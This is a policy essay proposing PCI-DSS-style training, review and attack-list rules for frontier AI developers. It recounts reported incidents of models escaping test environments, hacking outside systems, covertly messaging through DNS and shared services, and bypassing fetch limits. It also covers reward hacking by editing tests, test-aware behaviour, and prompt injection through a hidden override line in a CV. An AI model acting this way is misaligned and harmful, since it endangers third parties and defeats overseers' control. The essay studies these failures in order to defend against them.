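Nine programmers improved their severity-weighted scores, two stayed the same and one got worse. That is a large effect for a course that left the AI model unchanged. However, the study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Two of its authors also judged the programs themselves. Each programmer was tested only once after the course, so the study does not show how long the benefit lasts, which a regulator would need to know to choose a 12-month training interval.

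Training probably helps most with the mistakes it specifically addresses. The average program still had more than nine weaknesses after training. The argument for requiring it is largely that a few days a year per engineer is a minor expense for a frontier developer. The main danger is that a company or its regulator would treat full attendance as evidence of safety.

The quality of training also varies widely. Ryan and colleagues surveyed 962 programmers, and only 39.6% said they had ever been offered relevant training. One described the training as "Read this document that says we are security focused, and then sign off". The studies that Ryan and colleagues reviewed, mostly based on interviews and observation, support training that relates to people's own work and continues throughout the year. The researchers regard annual or rarer training as a sign that a company mainly wants to prove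 compliance, yet a single session a year satisfies Requirement 6.2.2.

### Who builds a model

PCI SSC's phrase "software development personnel" would fit an AI company badly. It would cover a programmer who designs the buttons on a chat page, but arguably not someone who chooses the model's training data. A better rule would cover anyone whose work can change how a model behaves, what it can access, or what the company knows about its dangers.

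| Role | A mistake this person could make | What the training should cover |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher who designs rewards | Rewarding a model for passing tests that it can edit | How models exploit flaws in scoring |
| Member of a data team | Letting the answers to a safety test into the training data | Checking data and tracing its origin |
| Builder of test environments | Leaving a supposedly sealed environment connected to the internet | Isolating a system and verifying the isolation |
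| Infrastructure engineer | Releasing a different version from the one the testers examined | Control of versions and access |
| Evaluator | Treating a low score as proof that the model lacks an ability | Drawing out abilities and judging the limits of a test |

The training requirement should also cover managers who approve releases, because they can't make much use of an evaluation report they don't understand. It should cover suppliers too, since an AI company that buys its training environments from a contractor runs the same risks as one that builds them. Requiring that training suit the job keeps this manageable. A person hired for a week to rate a model's answers might need an hour of instruction, while a reward designer might need several days.

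### Is there an agreed body of knowledge to teach?

Established material already exists for part of the training syllabus. Industries such as aviation and chemicals have used hazard analysis and failure analysis for decades, and both would be useful to AI engineers.

Hazard analysis starts with a harm and works back to the conditions that would allow it. An AI agent can destroy a client's files only if it has permission to delete them, it misunderstands its task or wrongly decides that deleting them would help, and the client has no backup. An engineer can remove the permission in a minute, but preventing every misunderstanding is much harder, so engineers who use this analysis direct their effort towards permissions and backups.

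In failure analysis, engineers start with one part of a system and list the ways it could fail, the effects of each failure, and how they could notice and prevent it. The part might be a reward that gives a model one point whenever its program passes a set of tests. The model could earn the point by editing the tests instead of fixing the program, and further training would then strengthen a habit of tampering with checks. The engineers could notice this by running a second set of tests that the model can't access. They could prevent this form of cheating by denying the model permission to change the test files.

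Both methods suit the system around a model better than the model itself. Engineers can list the ways a valve fails because they have seen thousands of valves fail. Nobody has a comparable list for the inside of a neural network, and a new model may fail in a way that no earlier one did, so a trainee could fill in a careful table and still miss the main danger.

The rest of the syllabus covers the known failures of AI systems. Some have remedies that every engineer should know, such as repeating the safety tests after further training, but others have no reliable remedy. For example, an examiner can ask a trainee to explain why a model might behave well only in tests, and why current methods may not detect this, but can't mark a proposed solution right or wrong. The course should make clear which problems are unsolved, so that engineers don't finish it overconfident.

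PCI SSC names the topics and lets companies write the course. An AI rule could do the same, with its own list of attacks to teach, but each company might then teach its existing methods as the correct ones. Security auditors in the literature that Ryan and colleagues reviewed periodically look at programmers' recent mistakes and give a short course on just those. An AI company could partly reduce the risk by likewise teaching staff about its own accidents and near misses from the past year. This requires no agreed theory and keeps the course up to date, though company lawyers may object to a written record of the accidents.

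### When a model writes the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code in April 2026, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Kanchwala's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026) notes that engineers approve that code. Other companies seem to be behind. In a survey cited by EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025.

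Remarks by company staff are less reliable. Fortune (2026) reported that the head of Anthropic's coding product said on X in January 2026 that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated, a rounder, higher figure than the one Anthropic published for May. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* advises against relying heavily on off-the-cuff statements about this by Anthropic's chief executive. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that the percentage was no longer a relevant measure at his company, according to Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*.

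The exact percentage matters far less for a training rule than how engineers' jobs have changed. Engineers at these companies now mostly direct models and check the models' work, and each engineer is responsible for far more code. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

An engineer might ask a model to build a training environment overnight and get back 4,000 lines of code with a flaw in the scoring. An assessor applying 6.2.2 would still pass the company, because the engineer's training record is up to date. The model isn't "personnel", so the rule doesn't require anyone to check its competence in scoring.

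One response is to train people for the job they now have, as Kharma and colleagues did when they taught programmers what to specify in their instructions to a model. Engineers also need practice in judging code they no longer write, especially if they review it before release. One Anthropic employee reported having written no code for about five months.

The company could also make the model itself pass a competence test. Testing a model is easier than testing people, because a company can set it a thousand tasks in an afternoon. It is also more important, because a programmer who doesn't understand a certain kind of mistake will repeat it in their own work, while a model with the same gap could repeat it throughout the company's code. A 12-month interval would be too long. The company may replace the model several times in a year, so it should test each new version before putting it to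 work.

A model can also make mistakes that it would identify if asked. Kharma and colleagues cite research on an early version of ChatGPT, which often wrote insecure programs even though it could recognise and explain the vulnerabilities. Today's models are far better at programming, but the test should still consist of ordinary tasks that don't mention safety. A model might detect that it is being tested and work more carefully than usual, so the company should also check samples of the model's real work.

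An AI company that uses its own model to write code would be testing its own product, so the assessor should keep some of the test tasks secret. A trained person also has to remain responsible for whatever the model writes, because a model has no career or licence to lose.

### A draft clause

The developer must give safety training to everyone whose work can change a model's behaviour, its access to other systems, or the evidence about its dangers. Each person must complete the training before starting such work, at least every 12 months afterwards, and whenever the job's methods change substantially. The training must suit the job and cover hazard analysis, failure analysis, known AI failures and the developer's own recent incidents. It must end with a practical test.

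Before an AI model writes code or data used to develop other models, the developer must test that version of the model on ordinary tasks in which safety matters. A named person who has passed the practical test must take responsibility for the model's work.

*Objective:* The people and models that build the system can recognise and avoid the dangerous mistakes that are common in their work.

*Testing procedure:*

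1. Compare the training records with the list of accounts that can change training code, data, rewards, test environments or weights. Identify anyone who has access but no current training, and check separately that the managers who approve releases have completed theirs.
2. Examine the course material and test results, and interview a sample of staff about a recent incident and what they changed because of it.
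3. Give a sample of staff a piece of work from their own field with planted mistakes, and record how many they find.
4. Compare the versions of AI models named in the code and data records with those in the competence test records. Set each current version some tasks that the developer has not seen, and examine a sample of its real work.
5. For a sample of changes written by a model, identify the person responsible and ask that person to explain what the change does and how it could fail.

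## Independent review before release

Trained programmers still make mistakes, so under PCI DSS Requirement 6.2.3 a company must also review all its bespoke and custom software before releasing it "into production or to customers". Production means the systems that do a company's real work, not the ones where programmers build and test. So the requirement covers even a program that only the company's own staff will use.

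The review must check that the code follows secure coding guidelines and look for existing and emerging kinds of vulnerability. The company must make the necessary corrections before release. PCI SSC's guidance suggests looking for insecure use of outside components, logs that would record sensitive data, and hidden features such as backdoors. It also suggests checking how the program behaves, because some mistakes aren't in any single line of code. For instance, a refund page may let a customer claim the same refund twice even though every line is sound.

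Companies can review code by hand, with automated tools or both. For manual reviews, Requirement 6.2.3.1 adds two conditions. The reviewer must be someone other than the author, from inside or outside the company, who knows how to review code and how to write it securely. Management must then review and approve the change. "Management" includes anyone with formal responsibility for controlling releases who neither wrote nor reviewed the code, so each manually reviewed change involves at least three people.

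Neither condition applies to a company that relies entirely on automated review. This exemption was reasonable when automated review meant a scanner, a program that searches code for known patterns of mistakes, because the scanner hadn't written the code. It is much less reasonable now that an AI model can review a change it wrote, which the wording of 6.2.3 appears to allow.

The assessor reads the company's procedures, interviews the people responsible and examines evidence that the company reviewed its changes, but these steps don't measure how good the reviews were.

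### Controlling changes

Requirement 6.5 covers changes to any part of the production systems, including products the company bought. For each change, the company must record the reason, describe the change and its effect on security, and get documented approval from an authorized person. It must test that the change doesn't weaken security, and have a way to return to a secure state if the change fails. After a significant change, it must confirm that all applicable PCI DSS requirements are in place on the new or changed systems.

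The company must keep its development and test systems separate from production and enforce the separation with access controls. PCI SSC explains that test systems are often less secure because they change constantly. The company must also divide people's roles, so that only reviewed and approved changes reach production and two people would have to collude to hide a bad one. In a small firm, one programmer may hold both roles by using separate accounts, such as one with wide powers on the test system and one with ordinary user access to production. Real card numbers must stay out of test systems unless the company protects those systems to the full standard. The company must remove test data and test accounts before a system enters production.

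An AI developer could adopt most of this with little change. It could record why it altered a training run, keep the previous version of a model so it can revert to it, and prevent test versions without safeguards from reaching customers.

The separation of test and production systems needs more thought when applied to AI developers. In a payment company, an attacker might use a weak test system to reach production. In an AI company, the danger can start inside the test system, because a capable model may try to get out and could then reach other people's computers. A payment company can accept somewhat looser controls on its test system as long as the barrier to production holds, but an AI developer probably needs its tightest controls there.

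### How much do reviewers find?

Code reviewers miss many vulnerabilities. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the average was between two and three. More experienced reviewers weren't necessarily better. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so they may have done better partly because they reported more issues overall.

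These reviewers were new to the code. PCI SSC recommends giving reviewers applications they already know, and a company's own staff might well do better. It also warns that review is tiring and works best on small amounts of code at a time, and suggests monitoring reviewers' workload. But this is only guidance, so a company with exhausted reviewers can still meet the requirement.

What reviewers are looking for seems to greatly affect what they find. *Less Is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment with 150 participants, most of them experienced developers. Asking participants to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, although PCI SSC recommends checklists. An AI rule should probably require a separate safety review, because someone checking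 whether a change works may not notice that it is dangerous.

A second reviewer helps, but less than one might expect. If each reviewer independently caught a third of the mistakes, two reviewers would catch 56% and three would catch 70%. Real reviewers tend to miss the same difficult mistakes, so the true figures would be lower. This problem is worse when the reviewers are copies of one AI model.

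### What can a reviewer read?

When a payment program misbehaves, a reviewer can usually find the lines of code responsible. Researchers can interpret parts of a trained model, but nobody can approve one by reading its weights.

But a reviewer can examine what went into the model, where the developer runs it, and how it did in tests.

| Item | What a reviewer could find | What a reviewer could easily miss |
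|---|---|---|
| Training data | Answers to safety tests, private records, a source the company had ruled out | A few harmful examples among billions |
| Reward code | Points the model can earn without doing the task | A loophole that only a more capable model would find |
| Run configuration | The wrong model version, a missing filter, excessive permissions | Settings that are dangerous only in combination |
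| Test environment | An open internet connection, real passwords | A way out through an obscure service |
| Evaluation results | Missing tests, tests of an older version, too little effort to draw out abilities | Good behaviour that depends on the model recognising the test |

Reward code is the closest to ordinary software, and reviewing it may be the best use of a reviewer's time, since a short program can shape how a model treats millions of people. A developer might, for example, reward a customer-service model whenever the customer doesn't write back. The code could run exactly as its author intended and still train the model to make people give up. A reviewer looking only for coding errors would approve it, so reviewers also need to work out which behaviour would earn the highest score and whether anyone would want it.

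Nobody can read all the training data, but people can review the programs that select and filter it, read samples, and search for particular things that shouldn't be there.

Evaluation results come closest to PCI SSC's advice to check how a program behaves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring during training and staff use, simulated deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to expose bad behaviour. A reviewer should want results from several of these methods, because a model that recognises a fixed test is less likely to recognise every situation in weeks of real work.

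### When is a model "released"?

Requirement 6.2.3 covers internal software, so an AI rule with the same wording would require a review before staff used a model for real work, not just before customers did, although even that may be too late.

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a rule that took effect only on release would not have applied to it.

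OpenAI has since tightened its requirements for training, testing and release, and described them on 18 November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The fullest account of it is 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model may move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

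During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. It says this stage calls for strict controls partly because the models haven't completed the safety training and reviews needed for release. It also notes that researchers sometimes use models on an unusual scale, as when they set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Finally, models take huge numbers of actions during training that no person reviews individually.

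Internal deployment begins when OpenAI's staff use the model outside its isolated environment. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. Before allowing it, the company tests how the model behaves and how easily monitors can follow its actions. Some tests look for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of real programming work to see what the model tends to do. OpenAI also installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public.

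Before external deployment, the company runs more evaluations and automated attacks on its safeguards, and for its most capable models it brings in outside testers. It also reviews the alerts its monitors raised during internal deployment. Internal deployment therefore provides evidence for the release decision that a single review on the day of release could not.

An earlier case shows the value of that evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. It had gone through the company's existing evaluations, but during limited use by staff it did things those evaluations had not revealed, including getting around the restrictions on its environment. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added safeguards and then restored limited access. A careful reviewer of the original results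 would probably have approved the model.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This check during the research stage seems right because a dangerous ability can appear partway through training.

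OpenAI's scheme has more stages than the card rule, but it is harder to tell how independent its reviews are. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, may check decisions at each stage, and a board committee oversees them, according to 日本時事新聞. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group makes recommendations that the company's leadership can approve or reject. The card industry also lets colleagues review one another, so internal review isn't a fault by that standard. But an executive deciding on a frontier model may have a far larger financial incentive to approve it than a shop manager usually has to approve a code change.

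The company sometimes decides against release. In September 2026 it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (Smith, 2026). But it can still change its own procedure, and a rule modelled on 6.2.3 would remove that freedom.

### Would review have caught the failures of 2026?

#### Hacking tests with an open connection

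Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the real internet. According to Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, in one of the incidents.

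An independent review would very probably have caught the misconfiguration. The reviewer could have checked the claim that the environment had no internet access by trying to open an outside website from inside it, which would have taken minutes. The person who built the environment could have run the same test, but someone who already believes a network is sealed has little reason to do so.

Copying 6.2.3 word for word might have left a gap, though, because it doesn't cover off-the-shelf products. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the misconfiguration was in a third party's evaluation environment. 6.2.3 would cover that environment only if the third party had built it specifically for Anthropic, which shouldn't matter. An AI rule should cover every environment in which a developer runs its models, whoever built it.

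Finding the mistake afterwards took far more work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models had done, and identified three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, so the company didn't discover the fourth incident, from January, until August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. An up-to-date inventory of test environments and their connections would presumably have made the first search more reliable, and reviewers could maintain one during their reviews.

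Anthropic attributes the incidents both to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models, which were motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Closing the connection after a configuration review would have prevented the harm, but it would not have fixed either fault in the models.

#### A test with deliberate internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, saw similar behaviour for a different reason. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately enabled, as was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

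A reviewer who compared this configuration with the plan would have found no mistake, because the plan included internet access. The rule would have caught the problem only if it had also required the tester to justify that access. Standard practice would have been a poor justification for giving a model without its usual safeguards both a hacking task and a live internet connection. AISI no longer enables internet access by default.

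The case also shows the limits of a rule that applies only to developers. Because the test was AISI's, Anthropic's reviewers might have had no power to change the configuration, though they could have asked about it before handing over the model.

#### Actions on real websites

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported less serious behaviour on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. The company said the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact.

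Review before release would probably have caught only the last of these. Short links that redirect to other addresses are an old way around web filters, and a security reviewer reading the fetch tool's code might well have thought of them. The other failures didn't require a configuration mistake, only that Claude misuse the web access it had been given. A reviewer could have found this in advance only if the evaluations had included similar opportunities for misuse, such as a form the model could submit but shouldn't. Now that the failures are public, an AI rule could require developers to test for them.

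#### OpenAI's leaks

OpenAI's two escapes fall in between. In the July incident, models wrote files to a service that stored software components for the company's researchers. They used it to pass messages between agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, and to reach the internet. A reviewer who listed every service the models could write to would have had a fair chance of noticing that they all shared this one, but would have found it harder to predict what the models would do with it.

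The second escape came from a flaw in a training environment's settings for the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates the names of websites into numerical addresses. On 20 September, the flaw let an agent working on a task that involved searching send questions to an outside chatbot through DNS. Security specialists know that DNS can carry hidden messages, so a specialist might have caught the flaw. A general reviewer could easily have approved the environment after confirming that ordinary web pages wouldn't load.

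日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of its research environments. The card industry's drafters almost certainly did not have this kind of review in mind, but it seems more promising for finding leaks from such environments than relying on a tired reviewer to read configuration files.

Review did best where someone had made a mistake in a system that people can inspect, and worst where the systems worked as planned but the model behaved badly. The incidents of 2026, particularly the four that began with one bad configuration, therefore offer some support for premise 1 of the argument for a card-style rule, but they are too few to show how often recognisable failings cause incidents.

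### AI as a reviewer

At a company where models write most of the code, models will also review much of it. The PCI Security Standards Council has published non-binding principles on the use of AI in payment systems. It accepts that AI systems may create, test and deploy software, but says that a company should not fully automate the whole process and that a person should always be responsible for overseeing it from end to end. It also says that AI systems shouldn't do anything that requires formally accepting responsibility, such as giving management approval, because they cannot accept it. They may provide input to a decision and carry it out once a person has approved it.

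The principles allow very different levels of human oversight. In the Council's example, an AI system works out which patches a company needs and installs them. Depending on the risk, a person may approve the patches for each system separately or give blanket approval for all systems. In software development, a blanket approval could let one model write the code, another review it and a third deploy it. The only person involved might be a manager who signs a form every quarter and wouldn't catch any flaws in the code.

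AI is useful for reviewing code because it doesn't tire, can read every change, and can run a thousand variations of a test. It may also find mistakes in its own code when prompted to look for them.

If the author and reviewer are copies of the same AI model, they may share the same weaknesses. The PCI Security Standards Council separates people's roles because two employees would have to agree to hide something, and one of them might refuse or report the other. Two copies of a model could fail in the same way without any agreement. If one overlooks a kind of mistake, the other probably will too, and if training has given the model a tendency to cheat, both copies have it. The Council recommends treating an AI system as a potential "malicious insider" when analysing threats, which implies that a company shouldn't let a model approve its own work.

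Using another developer's model as the reviewer would help, although models trained on similar data may still share some weaknesses. Companies may refuse to give a rival's model access to their most valuable code. A more practical rule might require them to give the reviewing model different training and instructions from the model that wrote the code, and to measure how many planted mistakes it finds in that model's code.

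OpenAI found that each step its long-running model took could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. Code review has the same weakness. PCI SSC advises reviewers to read small amounts of code at a time so they stay alert, but a model could spread a dangerous change over ten harmless-looking edits. A person or an automated system therefore has to review the combined result before release.

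OpenAI responded with an automated monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the model's work. The company tested its new safeguards by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. These results are encouraging, but the test was small, the replays couldn't reproduce the original situations exactly, and OpenAI evaluated the safeguards itself.

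### Can human review keep pace?

Engineers at a frontier developer could fairly object that no human reviewer can keep up. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts after its incidents, a first automated scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review. A person reading one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read them all. Anthropic had Claude review them instead, and it is hard to see what else the company could have done.

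Most changes to an AI company's code have little bearing on safety, so people may not need to review them all. The changes that matter most are to network rules, permissions, reward code, the filters on a released model, and the monitoring system. A rule could reserve human review for these and let models check the rest. But the developer would have to decide which changes need human review and would have an incentive to keep the list short. A model could also put a dangerous change in code that nobody considered important. Random checks of the remaining code would reduce both problems but not eliminate them.

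Another reply is that a developer that wants to release tomorrow can wait a week for review, much as a payment firm must correct its code before release even if its customers are impatient. This is a serious reply, because a review that never delays a release is unlikely to be finding much. But waiting also has serious drawbacks. The developer may lose ground to a competitor that doesn't wait, particularly one in a country without the rule, and delaying an urgent security fix can itself do harm. An emergency procedure could allow urgent fixes to be released first and reviewed immediately afterwards.

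Human approval also shouldn't delay a decision to stop. When OpenAI's agent sent messages out through DNS in September, a monitoring system detected it within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The company stopped the job two and a half hours after that. OpenAI now stops work automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞, and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

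The Council's principles similarly allow AI systems to isolate a payment network under attack without waiting for a person, but warn that an attacker might abuse this power to shut down a company's services. A false alarm during a training run wastes computing time, which is expensive but recoverable. An AI rule should therefore require a person's approval to start or release something, but not to stop it.

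### A draft clause

The developer must complete an independent review at each of these points:

- before starting or substantially changing a training run or test in which a model can act on computer systems
- before staff use a model outside its isolated environment
- before anyone outside the company gets access to the model

The review must cover the training data, reward code, configuration, environment and evaluation results that exist at that point, including anything a supplier provided. Any access to the internet or to other organisations' systems requires a written reason and separate approval.

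The reviewer must understand how such systems fail and must not have made the item under review. A model may assist, but it must not be the only reviewer of its own work or another version's work. The item must also be approved by a person who is formally responsible for the decision and who neither made nor reviewed the item. The developer must correct dangerous faults before going ahead.

Automated systems may stop a run without approval. Only a person may authorise a restart.

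*Objective:* Nobody can bypass the review, and it finds the dangerous mistakes that a competent specialist could find.

*Testing procedure:*

1. Trace a selection of recent training runs, tests and releases back to their reviews. Confirm that the versions match, that each approval came first, and that different people made, reviewed and approved the work.
2. Try to reach the internet from inside several test environments by more than one route, and compare the result with the access the developer recorded.
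3. Plant mistakes in reward code, configurations and evaluation reports, including one mistake spread over several small changes. Count how many the human and automated reviewers find.
4. Ask the people who approve releases to explain a recent decision, and examine cases in which they refused or delayed one. If there are none, find out why.
5. Trigger the alarm on a harmless run and measure how long the developer takes to stop it.

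## A list of attacks that developers must address

Requirement 6.2.4 names the attacks that programmers must guard against while they write software, before any reviewer sees it. PCI SSC requires a company's programmers to have defined engineering techniques, and to use them, to "prevent or mitigate" common attacks on bespoke and custom software. The list is open-ended but includes at least these six kinds:

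1. injection attacks, in which a program runs an outsider's text as a command
2. attacks on data and data structures, such as input too long for the memory set aside for it
3. attacks on cryptography that is weak or that programmers have used wrongly
4. attacks on business logic, which abuse a program's own features, such as claiming one refund twice
5. attacks on access control, which get around logins and permissions
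6. attacks through any vulnerability that the company ranks as high-risk under Requirement 6.3.1

The item on high-risk vulnerabilities keeps the list current. Under 6.3.1 a company must follow recognised sources of security news, such as alerts from national computer emergency teams, and rank each new vulnerability by risk. If researchers discover a new way to take over websites through uploaded images, and the company ranks the vulnerability as high-risk, its programmers need a technique against it even though the Council hasn't changed the standard.

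The drawback is that the company ranks its own vulnerabilities. If it ranks the image problem as medium risk, Requirement 6.2.4 may not apply. PCI SSC requires rankings to reflect industry best practice and potential impact, and its guidance adds that several modest vulnerabilities on one system can together amount to a serious one. An assessor can challenge a ranking that ignores this, but only if they notice it.

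To test compliance with 6.2.4, the assessor reads the company's procedures and interviews its programmers to verify that they use suitable techniques. The test does not require the assessor to inspect the code, even though for some of these attacks an inspection would show within minutes whether the software is protected.

### SQL injection, step by step

Many websites keep their data in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop lets customers look up their saved cards by typing a username, and a programmer builds the command by joining pieces of text:

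```
"SELECT last_four FROM cards WHERE username = '" + typed + "'"
```

If a customer types `tom`, the database receives this command and returns the last four digits of Tom's cards:

```
SELECT last_four FROM cards WHERE username = 'tom'
```

OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, from a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, has an attacker type `tom' or '1'='1` instead. In the shop's case the database would then receive:

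```
SELECT last_four FROM cards WHERE username = 'tom' or '1'='1'
```

The attacker's quotation mark ends the username early, so the database treats the rest of the text as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, every row in the table matches, and the page displays every customer's cards.

A parameterised query prevents this:

```
SELECT last_four FROM cards WHERE username = ?
```

The programmer writes the command first, with a question mark where the username belongs, and the program passes in the typed text separately. The database therefore never treats that text as a command. It searches for a customer whose username is literally `tom' or '1'='1` and finds no match.

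Almost every programming language supports parameterised queries. They can't supply a table name or sort order, so OWASP recommends accepting only values from a fixed list for those. It strongly discourages the older remedy of neutralising special characters in visitors' input, because nobody can guarantee that this stops every injection.

### What makes the rule enforceable

A rule against SQL injection works because the attack meets three conditions. Programmers understand the weakness: once the program has joined the programmer's text with the visitor's, the database has no way to separate them. A countermeasure exists that works however ingenious the attack is. An assessor can also check the code for that countermeasure by searching for commands that the program assembles from typed text. OWASP lists the words auditors should look for in certain database programs.

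Companies still do not always use the countermeasure. After attackers exploited SQL injection in a file-transfer product and affected thousands of organisations, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a *Secure by Design Alert*. It criticises manufacturers for still shipping the defect after two decades of documentation. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks SQL injection second, up from third. A mandatory list is easiest to justify for a defect like this, because it only requires companies to do something they already know works.

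The other items on the card industry's list fit the conditions less well. Missing permission checks rose from ninth place to fourth in MITRE's ranking. To notice one, a reviewer has to know who should have permission, which the code may not show. Attacks on business logic have no standard countermeasure, because each business has its own logic. The phrase "prevent or mitigate" doesn't distinguish attacks that programmers can rule out from those they can only make harder, a distinction that matters much more for AI.

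### Lists of attacks on AI

An AI rule could draw on lists of attacks that several organisations already maintain. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Someone attacking generative AI, which produces text, images or code, may want to make the system unavailable, corrupt its output, extract private information or misuse it for something forbidden. Most of the attacks have an identifying number that a rule could cite.

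MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, runs a knowledge base called ATLAS, which records attack techniques, countermeasures and real cases. MITRE now updates it monthly, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), and users can filter emerging techniques from mature ones. The project behind the recent growth added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques but only a little over 10 countermeasures. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because one countermeasure can work against several techniques, but it suggests that attackers are finding the work easier than defenders are.

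OWASP publishes two lists of ten security risks, one for applications built on language models and one for AI agents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 list for language-model applications in this order: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and improper handling of output. Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the list for AI agents in December 2025. That list adds dangers such as poisoned memory, forged messages between agents, and failures that cascade from one automated system to the next.

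The 2026 edition of OWASP's list is the first to compare experts' rankings with records of thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). Experts put prompt injection first, but it wouldn't have made the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes the low count to companies working hard to stop these attacks, so that fewer successful ones reach public databases. That is plausible, though low counts could also mean the experts overrate the danger. Either way, a regulator can't build its list from incidents alone, because the worst misuse of a frontier model may not have happened yet.

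These lists mainly serve companies that build products on someone else's model. Several of the 16 companies that Cunningham and Dotter thank for their work on ATLAS are banks, and none is OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A bank that rents a model can't inspect its training data, and the model's developer can't control which of the bank's documents the model reads. A rule for frontier developers should therefore take from these lists only the attacks a developer can address. It would also have to add theft of a model's weights, which NIST's index of attacks omits.

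### Why prompt injection has no parameterised query

Prompt injection is the obvious AI counterpart of SQL injection. Suppose a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and one applicant hides a line in white text telling the model to ignore its instructions and recommend an interview. If the model complies, it has treated an outsider's text as a command, as a database does in SQL injection.

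In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the resemblance between the two attacks is misleading. A database handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the boundary between them. A language model has no built-in boundary of this kind. If a recruiter gives it instructions and an applicant's CV, it receives both as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete remedy.

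Developers can make prompt injection harder by training models to prioritize the right instructions, marking outside text as data, and running detectors over all input. Microsoft found that marking outside text helps. But David C warns against any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection, and against filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

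A defence that usually works gives much less protection than it seems to when an attacker can keep trying. If each message has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 200 has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker would also learn from failed attempts. Repetition doesn't help against a parameterised query, because the two-hundredth attempt has no more chance of success than the first.

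David C says designers should assume that outsiders can always confuse the model, and should limit what a confused model can do. He favors a rule from an online discussion that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to forward the user's files, because the stranger couldn't. OWASP's 2026 list similarly advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict what the model may do and what its output can reach.

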